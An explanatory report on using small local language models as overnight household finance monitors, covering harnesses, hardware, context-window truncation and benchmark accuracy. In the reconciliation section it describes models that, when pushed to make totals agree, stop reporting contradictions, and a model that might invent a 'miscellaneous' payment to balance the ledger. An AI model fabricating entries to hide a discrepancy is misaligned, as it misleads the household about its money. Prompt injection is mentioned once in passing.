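# Small local AI models for ongoing personal tasks: reliability and safety in finance monitoring

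## What a local finance monitor is and how it runs

A local finance monitor is a program on a person's own computer that checks bank transactions, bills and spending on a schedule, using a language model to read them. A language model is software that generates text by repeatedly computing a likely next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far and adding it. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training the model on a large amount of text. ChatGPT uses hosted models, which run on a company's servers and which users reach over the internet. A local model is a file that the user stores and runs on their own machine. This requires a model with open weights, meaning that the developer offers the weights for download.

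A model with open weights may still be too large to run at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family includes a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Even its most compressed version in *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for local models, takes up 397 GB. The same family has a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a good laptop. Households can realistically use only small models, meaning those with up to about 35 billion parameters.

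A model only produces text, so it needs a harness to open a bank statement or send a message. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, carries out its requests and decides when to stop. The model makes these requests through tool calls, which are structured pieces of text such as a database query. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. Some people write their own harness. Others start from OpenClaw, which *Run OpenClaw For Free On NVIDIA RTX GPUs & DGX Spark* (Gore, 2026) describes as a "local-first" agent that runs continuously and draws on the user's files and apps.

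### One household, one night

A hypothetical but not unusual household has 160 transactions a month, or five or six new ones on an average night. At 2 a.m., for example, the harness starts a run, which is one scheduled execution of the monitor from start to final report. The model makes about ten tool calls during the run.

The harness does the first steps without the model. It fetches new transactions from the bank's data feed, or from an export file the user has saved, and drops any it already has. It adds the rest to the ledger, a database table with columns for date, payee, amount and category, and leaves the category blank. Then it assembles the model's input, which contains the standing instructions, the permitted categories and a description of each tool.

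The model's first tool call returns tonight's five transactions. Four are easy to categorize: a supermarket, a train ticket, the electricity bill, and a streaming subscription. The fifth is a card payment to "NRTHSD 0442", so the model makes a second call to search the ledger for the same payee and finds that the user filed a similar payment under "eating out" in March. A third call writes all five categories to the ledger. The fourth and fifth fetch the month's totals and the budget. The sixth fetches the list of expected bills, and the model makes two more calls to look for payments matching the two bills due this week. The rent has been paid, but the water bill hasn't. The ninth call reads the last few alerts so that the model doesn't repeat a recent warning. The tenth either sends an alert about the water bill or records that there is nothing to report.

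| Step | What the harness does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Fetches transactions, drops duplicates, stores the rest | Nothing |
| Categories | Looks up earlier payments, writes to the ledger | Reads each description and picks a category |
| Totals | Adds up the amounts in the database | Asks for the right period and categories |
| Bills and budget | Supplies due dates, expected amounts and limits | Judges whether a payment matches a bill and whether a gap matters |
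| Alert | Delivers the message, logs the run | Writes the message or stays silent |

Ordinary rules could handle many of the tasks in the right-hand column, such as checking whether a due date has passed. The model is useful where the text is messy, for example to recognize the gas bill when it arrives under a new supplier's name. The work could also be divided differently. A simpler harness could paste the whole month's statement into the input and ask for the total, leaving the model to do the addition instead of the database.

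The back-and-forth also lets the model fix its own mistakes. The United Nations University's *Local LLMs for Data Analysis* describes building Lattice, a data-analysis agent that can use a local model. In one setup, the harness ran the model's chart code only after the model had finished its answer. Four charts in a row failed on trivial column-name errors, and the model wrote a text summary instead. When the harness ran the code as a tool call and returned each error, the same prompt produced four charts. A finance monitor that queries a "merchant" column when the ledger's column is named "payee" would recover in the same way.

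Everything in a run has to fit in the context window, which is the most text, measured in tokens, that the model can process at once. That includes the instructions, every tool call and its result, and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Another setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of the next token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Unsloth recommends 1.0 for Qwen3.8, and at that setting two runs can categorize the same five transactions differently.

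### Models and hardware at the end of 2026

Which model a household can run depends mostly on memory, above all the memory on the graphics card. Most people shrink the model first by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits each so that it needs less memory. For running OpenClaw at home, NVIDIA, which makes the graphics cards in question, published these recommendations (the Qwen models are Alibaba's, Gemma is Google's):

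| Hardware | Recommended model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card with 6–8 GB | Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion |
| Graphics card with 12–16 GB | Qwen3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B | 9 or 12 billion |
| Graphics card with 24 GB or more | Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion |
| DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer with 64 or 128 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion |

NVIDIA removed the table from its instructions by 22 October 2026, though Gore gives the same list. It was already ageing. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran it from a 17 GB quantized file. (Willison calls 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably equipped laptop. The laptop in question had 128 GB of memory.)

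Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced, on 20 November, a model with 26.4 billion parameters that takes up about 20 GB. The company's researchers ran it offline during a flight on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, the download page of a popular program for running local models, specifies a Mac with at least 32 GB. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* lists more heavily quantized versions that need 13 to 15 GB of memory at three bits per weight and 9 GB at one bit. Ollama also promotes the model for finance tasks, but the scores listed alongside are for coding, tool use, web research, and reading screens and documents, not for maintaining a household ledger.

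The context window takes up memory in addition to the model itself. Qwen's model card gives Qwen3.8-27B a window of 262,144 tokens, but LM Studio, the program Willison used, set it to 8,192 by default, and the model used all of that up thinking about mundane problems. For OpenClaw, NVIDIA advises at least 32,000 tokens, and 64,000 or more where memory allows. *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth*, from the hardware seller GPU Partner, suggests 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for cards with 8 to 12 GB, but it is written for chat. The owner of a cheaper card may find that a 9-billion-parameter model fits but leaves too little memory for the context window an agent needs.

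OpenClaw's developers recommend much more powerful hardware than NVIDIA does. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two fully equipped Mac Studios or an equivalent machine, at about $30,000 or more. It allows a single 24 GB card only for lighter prompts, with longer waits. The two recommendations are for different uses. OpenClaw's is for a general assistant whose default tools include a web browser, a scheduler and messaging, and its sample configuration has a context window of 196,608 tokens. OpenClaw also recommends large models for safety, because small or heavily quantized ones are more open to prompt injection (text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction). A monitor that makes ten tool calls a night with a few narrow tools is much closer to the "lighter prompts" case. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it sells graphics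 cards. Neither recommendation comes with a measured success rate, so a household can conclude from NVIDIA's list that a model will load and run, but very little about whether it will handle a water bill correctly.

Speed matters less for a monitor that runs overnight than for a chat. When Willison asked Qwen3.8-27B for a single drawing, it took 21 minutes with the default reasoning setting and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning off, it took a little over two minutes. Twenty-one minutes is too long to wait in a chat, but ten answers at that pace would take three and a half hours, so a job that starts at 2 a.m. would finish by 5:30.

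### Why people run it at home

Privacy is usually the first reason to run the model locally, and it is a strong one for bank data because a year of card payments shows where someone shops, travels and sees a doctor. NVIDIA states that no data leaves the machine unless the user adds cloud or external integrations, but sending alerts to the user's phone through a messaging service counts as one. In the same instructions, NVIDIA strongly recommends running OpenClaw on a separate or isolated machine and warns against using a main computer with sensitive data. A finance monitor can't avoid sensitive data, so the best a household can do is copy only the ledger to the separate machine.

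Cost is a weaker reason than it sounds. Gore points out that an always-on agent can run up large bills with a hosted model, and UNU adds that retries are nearly free on hardware one already owns, while a provider charges for each. Both points suit a busy agent. The example household makes ten tool calls a night, and the saving on so small a workload would probably never pay for a graphics card bought for the purpose. The blogger Anand, who considers local models expensive in general, accepts "free" hardware such as an existing laptop as one of only three good reasons to use them. (The others are data too sensitive to send out, and wanting to learn.)

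Independence is another reason to run a model locally. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, lists freedom from token limits, subscriptions and the need for an internet connection. UNU wanted to rely less on a few models outside its control. For a monitor, the most useful benefit may be that a local model stays the same until the user replaces it. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, and a household that had spent a month checking how its monitor behaves would then have to start again.

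A household gives up capability by running a model locally. Anand asked a local agent to find an old blog post, using Gemma 4 E4B, a model in the 4-billion-parameter class, on an 8 GB card. It searched for 20 minutes and then crashed, while a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the post after a few searches. UNU gave the same analysis to a local Qwen3.6 model, whose size it does not state, and to Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet. The local model needed 44 tool calls and nine retries, abandoned two charts and ran out of its allotted turns just before finishing. Sonnet finished in one clean pass, but both models still produced six valid charts. Each comparison covers a single task, and neither task involved household money.

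### Reporting, advising, acting

How much the gap matters depends on what the household lets the monitor do. A monitor that only reports, like the nightly run above, tells the user what is in the ledger, such as that the water bill hasn't been paid or that groceries are at $412 of a $450 budget. A monitor that advises also recommends steps, such as postponing a purchase or moving money from savings before the rent is due. A monitor that acts pays the bill, makes the transfer or cancels the subscription itself. Some hosted personal agents already act and spend their users' money.

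Reporting is hard to separate from advising. "You have $38 left for groceries" is a report, but someone who reads it in a supermarket will treat it as advice, and if the figure is wrong they will make the wrong decision even though the model recommended nothing. The harness can, however, prevent the model from acting. If it offers no payment tool, and no general tool that could reach the bank another way, the model can't pay anyone, whatever it writes. Telling the model not to make payments is a much poorer safeguard. UNU's standing instructions included rules for how its charts should appear, but several weaker local models didn't follow them.

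### A job that nobody watches

In a chat, the user is the last check on every answer, but no one is looking when a finance monitor runs at two in the morning. When Willison asked Qwen3.8-27B for a drawing of a circle and got an elaborate animation, the mistake was obvious and harmless. One of UNU's local models drew a ranking with the axes swapped, putting country names where the numbers belonged. The code produced no error that could be returned to the model, but someone looking at the chart could see the problem at once.

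This is a silent failure, which means a run that ends without an error message but with a wrong or missing result. UNU describes an especially awkward kind, in which the model ends its turn normally after saying in its last sentence that it will take a step it never takes. In the household's case, the final text might be "Next I will check the water bill". The household gets no alert, but it gets none on a good night either, so it can't tell the two apart.

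An unattended model also has no user present to answer questions. If "NRTHSD 0442" had no match in the ledger, a user in a chat could say whether it was a café. The nightly monitor has to guess or leave the category blank, and any guess goes into the ledger. When the next payment to NRTHSD comes in, the model will search for earlier ones and find its own guess. It can't distinguish that guess from a category the user chose unless the harness has recorded the difference.

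## Errors in reading, sorting and adding up transactions

A wrong guess about "NRTHSD 0442" is a sorting error, and sorting is one of five steps between the bank's data and a warning on the user's phone. Extraction gets dates, payees and amounts out of the data. Classification sorts each transaction into a category. Matching connects a payment to evidence such as a bill or a receipt. Aggregation adds up the amounts, and interpretation is working out what the totals mean for the household. An error at any of these steps can be a silent failure.

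| Step | A possible error in the example household |
|---|---|
| Extraction | A $13 payment enters the ledger as a $13 refund |
| Classification | A $75.50 supermarket payment lands under "eating out" |
| Matching | October's water payment counts as November's, so the unpaid bill goes unnoticed |
| Aggregation | The ledger holds the right grocery payments, but the model writes $421 instead of $412 |
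| Interpretation | A transfer to savings counts as spending |

The errors need different fixes. A calculator would correct the grocery total but not the supermarket payment in the wrong category.

### Reading and sorting

Reading transactions is the easiest step to get right, because the harness can import the bank's data feed without the model. The model can misread numbers when the household gives it a PDF statement or a photo of a receipt, but even then this is probably not the main problem. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculation problems, errors from picking up the wrong number stayed low at every level of difficulty, while errors from using the wrong formula grew as the problems got harder.

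Classification is harder because payee descriptions are short and full of abbreviations. The closest published results are for business transactions. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports 60.4% accuracy for GPT-4o, a large hosted model given detailed category guidelines but no past transactions. A classifier trained for the task reached 73.4%. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) reports 68.67% accuracy for a system designed for that accounting software. A much simpler method, looking up the user's most similar past transactions, reached 65.80% on its own. This result supports the ledger search in the nightly run, as long as the past categories are right.

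A household has fewer and broader categories than a business, so its monitor should make fewer errors than this. But even a monitor that got only one payment in ten wrong would make 16 errors a month.

The most relevant evidence for small models is about picking the right transactions out of a bank statement. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 questions, such as which deposits count as large, adapted from questions mortgage officers had put to a working chatbot. Each question was paired with four synthetic applicants, making 188 cases. The statements cover 60 days and average about 34 transactions, roughly a tenth of what the example household would have in that time.

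| Model | Answers exactly right | List questions with a wrong extra transaction | List questions with a missing transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 32.3% | 72.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5% | 54.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 77.1% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

Toles and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of the transactions a model listed that were correct with the share of the correct transactions it found, so a partly correct list earns partial credit. Mistral Small 24B scored 38.5 out of 100 and Qwen3 32B scored 51.2. Both models wrongly included transactions far more often than they wrongly left them out. A nightly monitor with the same tendency would flag ordinary payments, and the false alarms would add up.

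These scores may understate what small models can do, because the basic prompt told the models not to think out loud, which rules out the reasoning that many small models depend on. The prompt, or the step that extracts the answer, may also be at fault in the yes-or-no results, where even a strong hosted model scored below chance. Half of those cases had the answer "yes", so guessing at random would get about 50%, but Mistral Small 24B got 35.7%, Qwen3 32B got 42.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hosted model, got 36.3%. The ranking of the models is probably more informative than the percentages.

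Toles and colleagues then asked each model to rate its confidence in every transaction it listed, from 1 to 5, and had ordinary code drop everything below 5. The share of list questions answered with at least one transaction that didn't belong fell from 72.3% to 44.3% for Mistral Small 24B and from 54.0% to 29.7% for Qwen3 32B. But the models also left out more transactions that did belong. For Mistral Small 24B, the share of questions with at least one missing rose from 18.0% to 30.7%. The new prompt also told the models to think out loud and state their assumptions, so the confidence rating may not explain all of the improvement. Whether a household should want this filter depends on the alert. For duplicate charges, a false warning that takes a minute to check is better than a missed charge that loses money.

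Asking the same question again is a limited safeguard against errors. When Mistral Small 24B answered one version of a question incorrectly, it also answered a second version, with different documents, incorrectly 86.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% after a correct answer. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs that a model applies consistently. Some questions are harder than others, which would produce a similar pattern. Either way, a monitor that confuses loan repayments with subscriptions this month will probably do so again next month.

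Some of these consistent errors depend on people's names. The researchers inserted deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked which could be of foreign origin. Qwen3 32B picked 30% of the deposits from people with English names and all of those from people whose names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Mistral Small 24B picked 20% of the first group and between 70% and 80% of the second. A household that asks its monitor to flag unusual or foreign payments could get a warning whenever a relative whose name is in one of these scripts sends a gift.

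### Matching and adding up

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested matching and aggregation unusually thoroughly. Models received bundles of business documents, such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, mixed with irrelevant ones. From each bundle, the model had to write journal entries, which record amounts moving from one account to another, and cite the documents behind every entry. It then had to produce a balance sheet showing what the business owns, what it owes and what remains for the owners. People wrote the accounting scenarios, and a program used them to generate the documents and compute the correct answers. A certified accountant reviewed 143 records covering every type of scenario and rejected none.

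The main test has 710 records. The documents agree with each other in 480 of them, and the other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction, such as a bank statement whose closing balance doesn't follow from its transactions. The correct response for these 230 is to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank.

Tumpati and colleagues scored the model in two ways on each of the 480 ordinary records. They checked the balance sheet the model wrote to the cent, and they checked the balance sheet that an ordinary accounting program produced from the model's journal entries.

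| Model (all hosted) | Model's own balance sheet correct | Balance sheet computed from its entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

No model got more than about 46% of its own balance sheets exactly right. For four of the six models, the version computed from the model's entries was right 26 to 41 percentage points more often. Both versions rely on the same entries, so misread documents can't explain the difference. These models had often worked out the individual amounts correctly and then added them up wrong. In the example household, such a model might list six grocery payments correctly and write the wrong total underneath.

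The table also shows that with perfect arithmetic, Gemini 3 Flash would still have got 45% of the balance sheets wrong, because entries were wrong or missing. GPT-5 would have gained nothing, since its totals already agreed with its entries. Grok-4.3 had only a small gap between its totals and its entries, but it wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have, so its totals were consistent with an incomplete set of books.

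Matching entries to documents was an even bigger problem. Tumpati and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Flash got an entry's accounts and amount right, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble telling similar documents apart rather than failing to follow instructions. A household's harness should therefore narrow the choice before the model matches anything. If the water bill is due on 20 November, the harness should give the model only the payments from the surrounding weeks, not a full year of payments to the same company.

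The panel contains no small model, and the only one whose name includes its size has 235 billion parameters. The accounting is also harder than a household's, with taxes, leases and foreign currency. Gemini 3 Flash got roughly nine in ten of its own balance sheets right at the easiest level and almost none at the hardest. A 9-billion-parameter model reading a grocery ledger may not show exactly the same gap. It might add up even less reliably, but it might also get more of the entries wrong, in which case a calculator would help less.

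*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on financial calculations, with all the numbers supplied in the question. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached the right final answer between about 24% and 65% of the time, while most of the large hosted models got 80% to 85%. The scoring accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one, which would allow an error of $22.50 on a $450 grocery budget. Qwen2.5 7B scored 65.4% and the newer Qwen3 8B only 32.3%, a gap that seems unlikely to reflect their arithmetic ability. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, also scored just 29.0%, so the format of the answers may have affected the scores of models that reason at length.

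An obvious response is to have the model proofread its own report. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well that would work. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 errors. GPT-4o inserted nearly all of the errors, and human experts then checked them. A model had to find each faulty sentence and name the type of error. Qwen2.5 7B got an F1 score of 9.85 out of 100. Qwen3 8B got 39.99, but only 17.44 with its reasoning switched off. GPT-4o got 48.34, and two finance students averaged 63.63 on a sample of 100 documents. Qwen3 8B scored 38.64 on a small English set, so the language of the documents doesn't explain the result.

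The results for each type of error matter more for a monitor. Qwen3 8B found 63% of impossible dates, such as 31 April, but only 8% of calculation errors. Qwen2.5 7B found less than 1% of the calculation errors. The documents are thousands of words long, so a one-page household report would be easier to check. Still, if a report lists six grocery payments correctly but gives a wrong total of $421, a small model is much more likely to accept the total than to correct it.

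### Deciding what the totals mean

A model can interpret transactions correctly and still add them up wrongly. *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that closely resembles household finance monitoring. A user who is planning to move has lost income because of an injury, and asks GPT-5.4, a large hosted model, to find the recurring habit that costs the most. The model gets four months of bank statements and is told to cite transactions, total each month's spending and compare it with the user's savings goal for March.

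GPT-5.4 correctly picked out convenience stores rather than gambling payments or subscriptions, and it found the savings goal. But every monthly total was wrong, partly because it counted withdrawals from cash machines inside the stores as purchases. The graders had allowed for this by also calculating totals with those withdrawals included, but the model's figures didn't match those either. It also called the spending "a strong sign this habit is draining money", although the user had asked for no speculation beyond the statements.

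This is one case chosen to illustrate errors, so it can't show how often they happen. The wider benchmark has 405 tasks from everyday life, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, solving 19.3% of them. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to meet every criterion, and tasks had about 13 on average. When Dou and colleagues required only 60% of the criteria, GPT-5.4 passed about 77% of the tasks. Most of its answers were therefore partly right, but a partly right bank report is awkward to use. The user in this case would have learned which habit to change but been misled about how much it cost.

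There is some evidence that training on personal finance can make a small model much better. In *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, Theerthala (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on about 19,000 personal finance questions from Reddit, with reasoning and answers generated by other language models. On 504 new questions, the tuned model beat the other models below 14 billion parameters and came close to those with 27 to 32 billion. If that result carried over to monitoring, a household could get close to the quality of a 27-billion-parameter model with a much cheaper graphics card.

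This result probably carries over to only part of the job. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, ranked the answers by accuracy, plausibility and relevance, without a correct answer for comparison. Their rankings mostly agreed, but that could be because both models favor the same style of advice. A separate test of 500 questions did have reference answers, but they came from the same process as the training data, which gives the tuned model an advantage. Neither test involved a ledger. The questions were like those people post on a forum, such as which debt to pay off first, and the text already included the relevant amounts.

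Theerthala reports that the tuned model's main weakness was inventing facts, especially about taxes and local rules, and that it did this least often in budgeting and debt management. The study therefore offers some support for using a tuned 8-billion-parameter model to explain a budget, but none for using it to calculate the figures.

### Leaving the sums to code

The main remedy is to have ordinary code do the arithmetic. The model turns a request into a query or a rule, the code computes the number, and a separate check compares the ledger with the bank's balance.

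Suppose the user writes, "Warn me when groceries pass 90% of the budget." The model's job is to fill in a short form: the category is groceries, the period is the current calendar month, the limit is $450 and the warning level is 90%. The harness stores this as a rule. On the night of 20 November it runs the rule against the ledger and finds six payments:

$64.20 + $71.85 + $58.40 + $92.10 + $49.95 + $75.50 = $412.00

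The $412.00 is above the warning level of $405 (90% of $450), so the harness triggers an alert. The model can write the sentence, but the harness should insert the $412.00, because the model can make mistakes even when copying a number.

Next comes reconciliation, which tests whether the ledger is complete. The balance at the start of the month, plus all the money that came in, minus all the money that went out, should equal the bank's current balance. The household started November with $1,830.00, received $4,350.00 and, according to the ledger, spent $3,961.50:

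$1,830.00 + $4,350.00 − $3,961.50 = $2,218.50

The bank reports $2,192.50, which is $26.00 less than the ledger balance. Either the ledger is missing a $26.00 payment, or it records a $13.00 payment as money received, which would shift the balance by twice that amount. Two people in the household had bought identical $26.00 train tickets on the same day, and the import step dropped one as a duplicate. With the second ticket back in the ledger, spending comes to $3,987.50 and the balances agree. Ordinary code caused this error, not the model. The bank's balance is a useful check on both because it doesn't depend on either.

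The balance must cover the same transactions as the ledger, so pending card payments must be included in both or left out of both. The check must also run separately for each account, because a transfer to savings lowers one balance and raises another.

The software company Red Hat published a working example of the first part in March 2026. In its spending monitor, a user describes an alert in plain English and a language model turns it into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The system tests the query on sample transactions and checks whether it overlaps with existing rules. The database then runs the query whenever new transactions arrive, and the model writes the alert if the conditions are met. Red Hat's article gives no figures for how often the queries are correct.

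Tumpati and colleagues gave models access to calculators and search tools, but the models rarely used them. The harness should therefore compute every total in the household's reports, whether or not the model asks for it.

### What a matching balance can't show

Reconciliation does not catch category errors. If the model files the $75.50 supermarket payment under "eating out", the ledger still agrees with the bank to the cent, but the grocery total falls to $336.50. That is below the $405 warning level, so no alert goes out.

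The same is true of a wrong query. If the model had filled in "the last 30 days" instead of "the current calendar month", the total on 20 November would include a $53.30 shop from 28 October and come to $465.30. The monitor would tell the household that it was $15.30 over budget when it had $38 left, even though the arithmetic was correct. One of Red Hat's own examples shows how easily this can happen: "Notify me if dining exceeds my 30-day average by 40%." That could refer to the price of one dinner or to a month's total, and a test on sample transactions can't reveal which one the user meant.

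Small models often write incorrect queries, at least on difficult databases. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a standard benchmark for turning questions into SQL. The 7-billion-parameter version got 42.6% right, the 14-billion version 52.0% and the 32-billion version 54.9%. Specialized training helps. The 7-billion-parameter OmniSQL reached 62.6% in tests for *LuthorSQL* (2026). Accuracy also varies with the dialect of SQL that the database uses. In *UniQL* (2026), Qwen3 8B got between a third and a half of the queries right, depending on the dialect.

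These rates understate how accurate a model would be on a ledger with one table and four columns. LuthorSQL's own model got 69.4% of BIRD's simple questions right and 39.3% of the challenging ones, and most household questions are simpler than BIRD's simple ones. But a wrong query often returns a believable number and no error message.

A household can avoid most of this risk, because it asks the same few questions every night. Someone can write the queries once for monthly totals, unpaid bills and remaining budget, with or without a model's help. They can then check the results against a month added up by hand. After that, the model chooses only a category and a period. The harness can also show the user each new rule in plain words, including the exact dates it covers, before the rule takes effect.

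A total can be correct even when the money is divided wrongly. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, includes one in which a model has to divide $40,000 among three recipients. Every attempt distributed exactly $40,000, but two large hosted models, Gemini and Grok, divided it wrongly in eight of eight and seven of eight attempts, respectively. In all 15 failures, one recipient got $165.00 too much and the others got $96.25 and $68.75 too little, which is consistent with leaving a $275 item out of the calculation. A monitor that splits the month's bills between two roommates could make the same kind of mistake, charging one too much and the other too little even though the shares add up to the correct total.

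When the balances disagree, the difference can be returned to the model with a request for a correction. Tumpati and colleagues tried this with three of their hosted models. The harness computed a balance sheet from the model's entries, showed the model where its own version differed without giving the correct answers, and allowed one revision. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. On 45 records where Gemini 3 Flash had written the right entries but the wrong balance sheet, one round of feedback fixed 84.4%, while generating three answers and having the accounting program choose the best one fixed only 28.9%.

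The same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictions in the documents. Their rate of correctly identifying one fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell by 13 points, which could be chance, but after a second round of feedback the drop was about 22 points. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a list of differences pushes the model to make the numbers agree when it should report that they can't be reconciled.

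In the example household, a model told to fix a $26.00 difference could add a $26.00 payment called "miscellaneous". The balances would then agree, and nobody would notice the missing train ticket. Invented entries can also get into an agent's own notes during a long run, even without pressure to make the totals match. It's safer for the harness to send an unexplained difference straight to the user and to give the model no tool that can add a payment to the ledger. If the model is allowed to revise its report, the harness can first prompt it to check whether any documents contradict each other, and save the answer before mentioning the totals.

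## What is lost when the context window fills

All of these checks depend on the model receiving everything the harness sent. The harness passes its text to a model server, a program such as Ollama or LM Studio that loads the weights and runs the model. If the text is too long for the context window, some servers cut part of it and run the model on the rest without returning an error.

### A token budget for one run

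Apple's *Managing the on-device foundation model's context window* estimates three to four characters per token. A ledger row with its ID, date, payee, amount and category takes about 95 characters in a common format for tool results, or 24 to 32 tokens. Dates and codes such as "NRTHSD 0442" usually split into more tokens than ordinary words, so 40 tokens per row is a safer estimate. At that rate, the household's 160 monthly transactions take up 6,400 tokens.

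FAUN.dev's *The Context Window*, part of a course on Ollama, counts about 110 tokens for the description of one simple weather tool, so eight tools of that size would need roughly 900. The other figures in this budget are assumptions for the example household.

| Item | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and categories | 800 |
| Descriptions of eight tools | 900 |
| Notes from earlier runs | 500 |
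| Ten tool calls and their results | 2,500 |
| Final report | 200 |
| **Nightly run** | **4,900** |
| All 160 transactions of the month | 6,400 |
| **Nightly run with the month pasted in** | **11,300** |
| Reasoning, 500 tokens before each tool call | 5,000 |
| **Everything together** | **16,300** |

The nightly run alone exceeds a 4,096-token window. It fits in 8,192 tokens, but not together with the month's transactions. A 16,384-token window holds everything with 84 tokens to spare. The length of the reasoning is the least predictable part. The 22,276 tokens of reasoning that Qwen3.8-27B generated for Willison's drawing would overflow even the 16,384-token window on their own.

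With reasoning off, an 8,192-token window has room for about 82 transactions, which the household reaches around the 16th. If the harness pastes in all the month's transactions so far, the monitor would work for the first half of each month, when the user might well be testing it, and start losing text in the second half, which would make the failure confusing.

Ready-made tools can use up the window much faster. LM Studio warns that some tool packages designed for large hosted models use so many tokens that they frequently overflow a local model's context. OpenClaw has a "lean mode" for local models that removes its three heaviest default tools: the browser, the scheduler and messaging. The example household doesn't need these tools, because its harness already starts the run and delivers the alert.

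### The window a household actually gets

A model's advertised context window, such as Qwen3.8-27B's 262,144 tokens, is the largest it supports. UCSB's *Context Windows*, a guide for the university's own users, lists a similar window for Gemma 4 26B. The model server's settings determine how much of the window is available, and the default is often far smaller than the maximum.

Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 GB of memory, 32,000 for cards with 24 to 48 GB, and 256,000 above that, though Ollama's FAQ still gives 4,096 for every machine. The cards for which NVIDIA recommends models of 4 to 12 billion parameters all have less than 24 GB, so their owners get a window too small for the nightly run unless they change the setting. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents.

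Reports of LM Studio's default context window differ. Chan, in *Continue.dev + LM Studio 2026*, gives 4,096 tokens for version 0.4.15 and warns that the user must raise it before loading the model, whereas Willison's copy used 8,192. With either program, it's best to check the loaded model's window. `ollama ps` displays it, and LM Studio's *Get Context Length* describes a function a harness can call to read it.

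OpenClaw checks the size of the context window before it calls the model and warns if the window is below 20% of what the model supports or 8,000 tokens, whichever is higher. It refuses to run below 10% or 4,000 tokens, but the 10% threshold doesn't apply if the user set the window size deliberately. For Qwen3.8-27B, 20% is about 52,000 tokens, so a user who limits the window to 32,000 should expect a warning.

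NVIDIA's recommended minimum for OpenClaw is also 32,000 tokens, about twice the largest total in the household's budget. That leaves a reasonable margin for a single run, but not for a conversation that continues from night to night. If the harness adds each run to the same conversation, the tool calls, results and reports take up another 2,700 tokens every night. Even without any reasoning, the window overflows on the twelfth night.

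### What the server removes

The outcome on the twelfth night depends on the server and its settings. The safest outcome is a refusal. In an example from Docker (2026), the server rejected a request of 8,860 tokens with an error message. No text is lost, but the household gets no report, so the harness has to pass the error on. LM Studio has a setting that stops the model mid-answer when the window is full and records the reason. A harness that doesn't check the reason could deliver half a report as if it were complete.

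Silent truncation is worse. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, Ollama drops the oldest messages until the rest fits, returns no error, and records the cut only in a detailed log that is off by default. In the source code of an older release, Ollama always keeps the latest message and any system messages, which normally hold the harness's standing instructions.

Suppose the user types "never treat the rent as unusual" as an ordinary chat message on the first night. By the twelfth night, this message is some of the oldest text in the conversation, so Ollama drops it. The monitor then flags the next rent payment, which is annoying but visible. If the lost message had been "always warn me about an unpaid water bill", the monitor could fail to warn the user, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

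Putting the rule in the system message helps, but not if the system message and the latest message don't fit in the context window together. In October 2025, a user of the document-search program RAGFlow reported this problem in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*. The user had set the window to 8,192 tokens in RAGFlow, but Ollama was still running Gemma 3 4B at 4,096, so it cut a 4,339-token prompt to fit. The user reported that the cut removed the instruction and that the model then made things up. The cut was only 243 tokens, or about 180 words, but a whole list of household rules could be that short.

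LM Studio can also shorten the text in two ways. A "rolling window" drops past messages, while "truncate middle" keeps the system prompt and the first user message and removes text after them. "Truncate middle" would keep the rent rule if it was the first message, but it might remove tonight's tool results. If an attached file is too long for the window, LM Studio instead searches it for relevant passages and gives the model only those. A year of the household's transactions would take up about 77,000 tokens, so a user who attached them and asked for total spending could get a total based on a few fragments.

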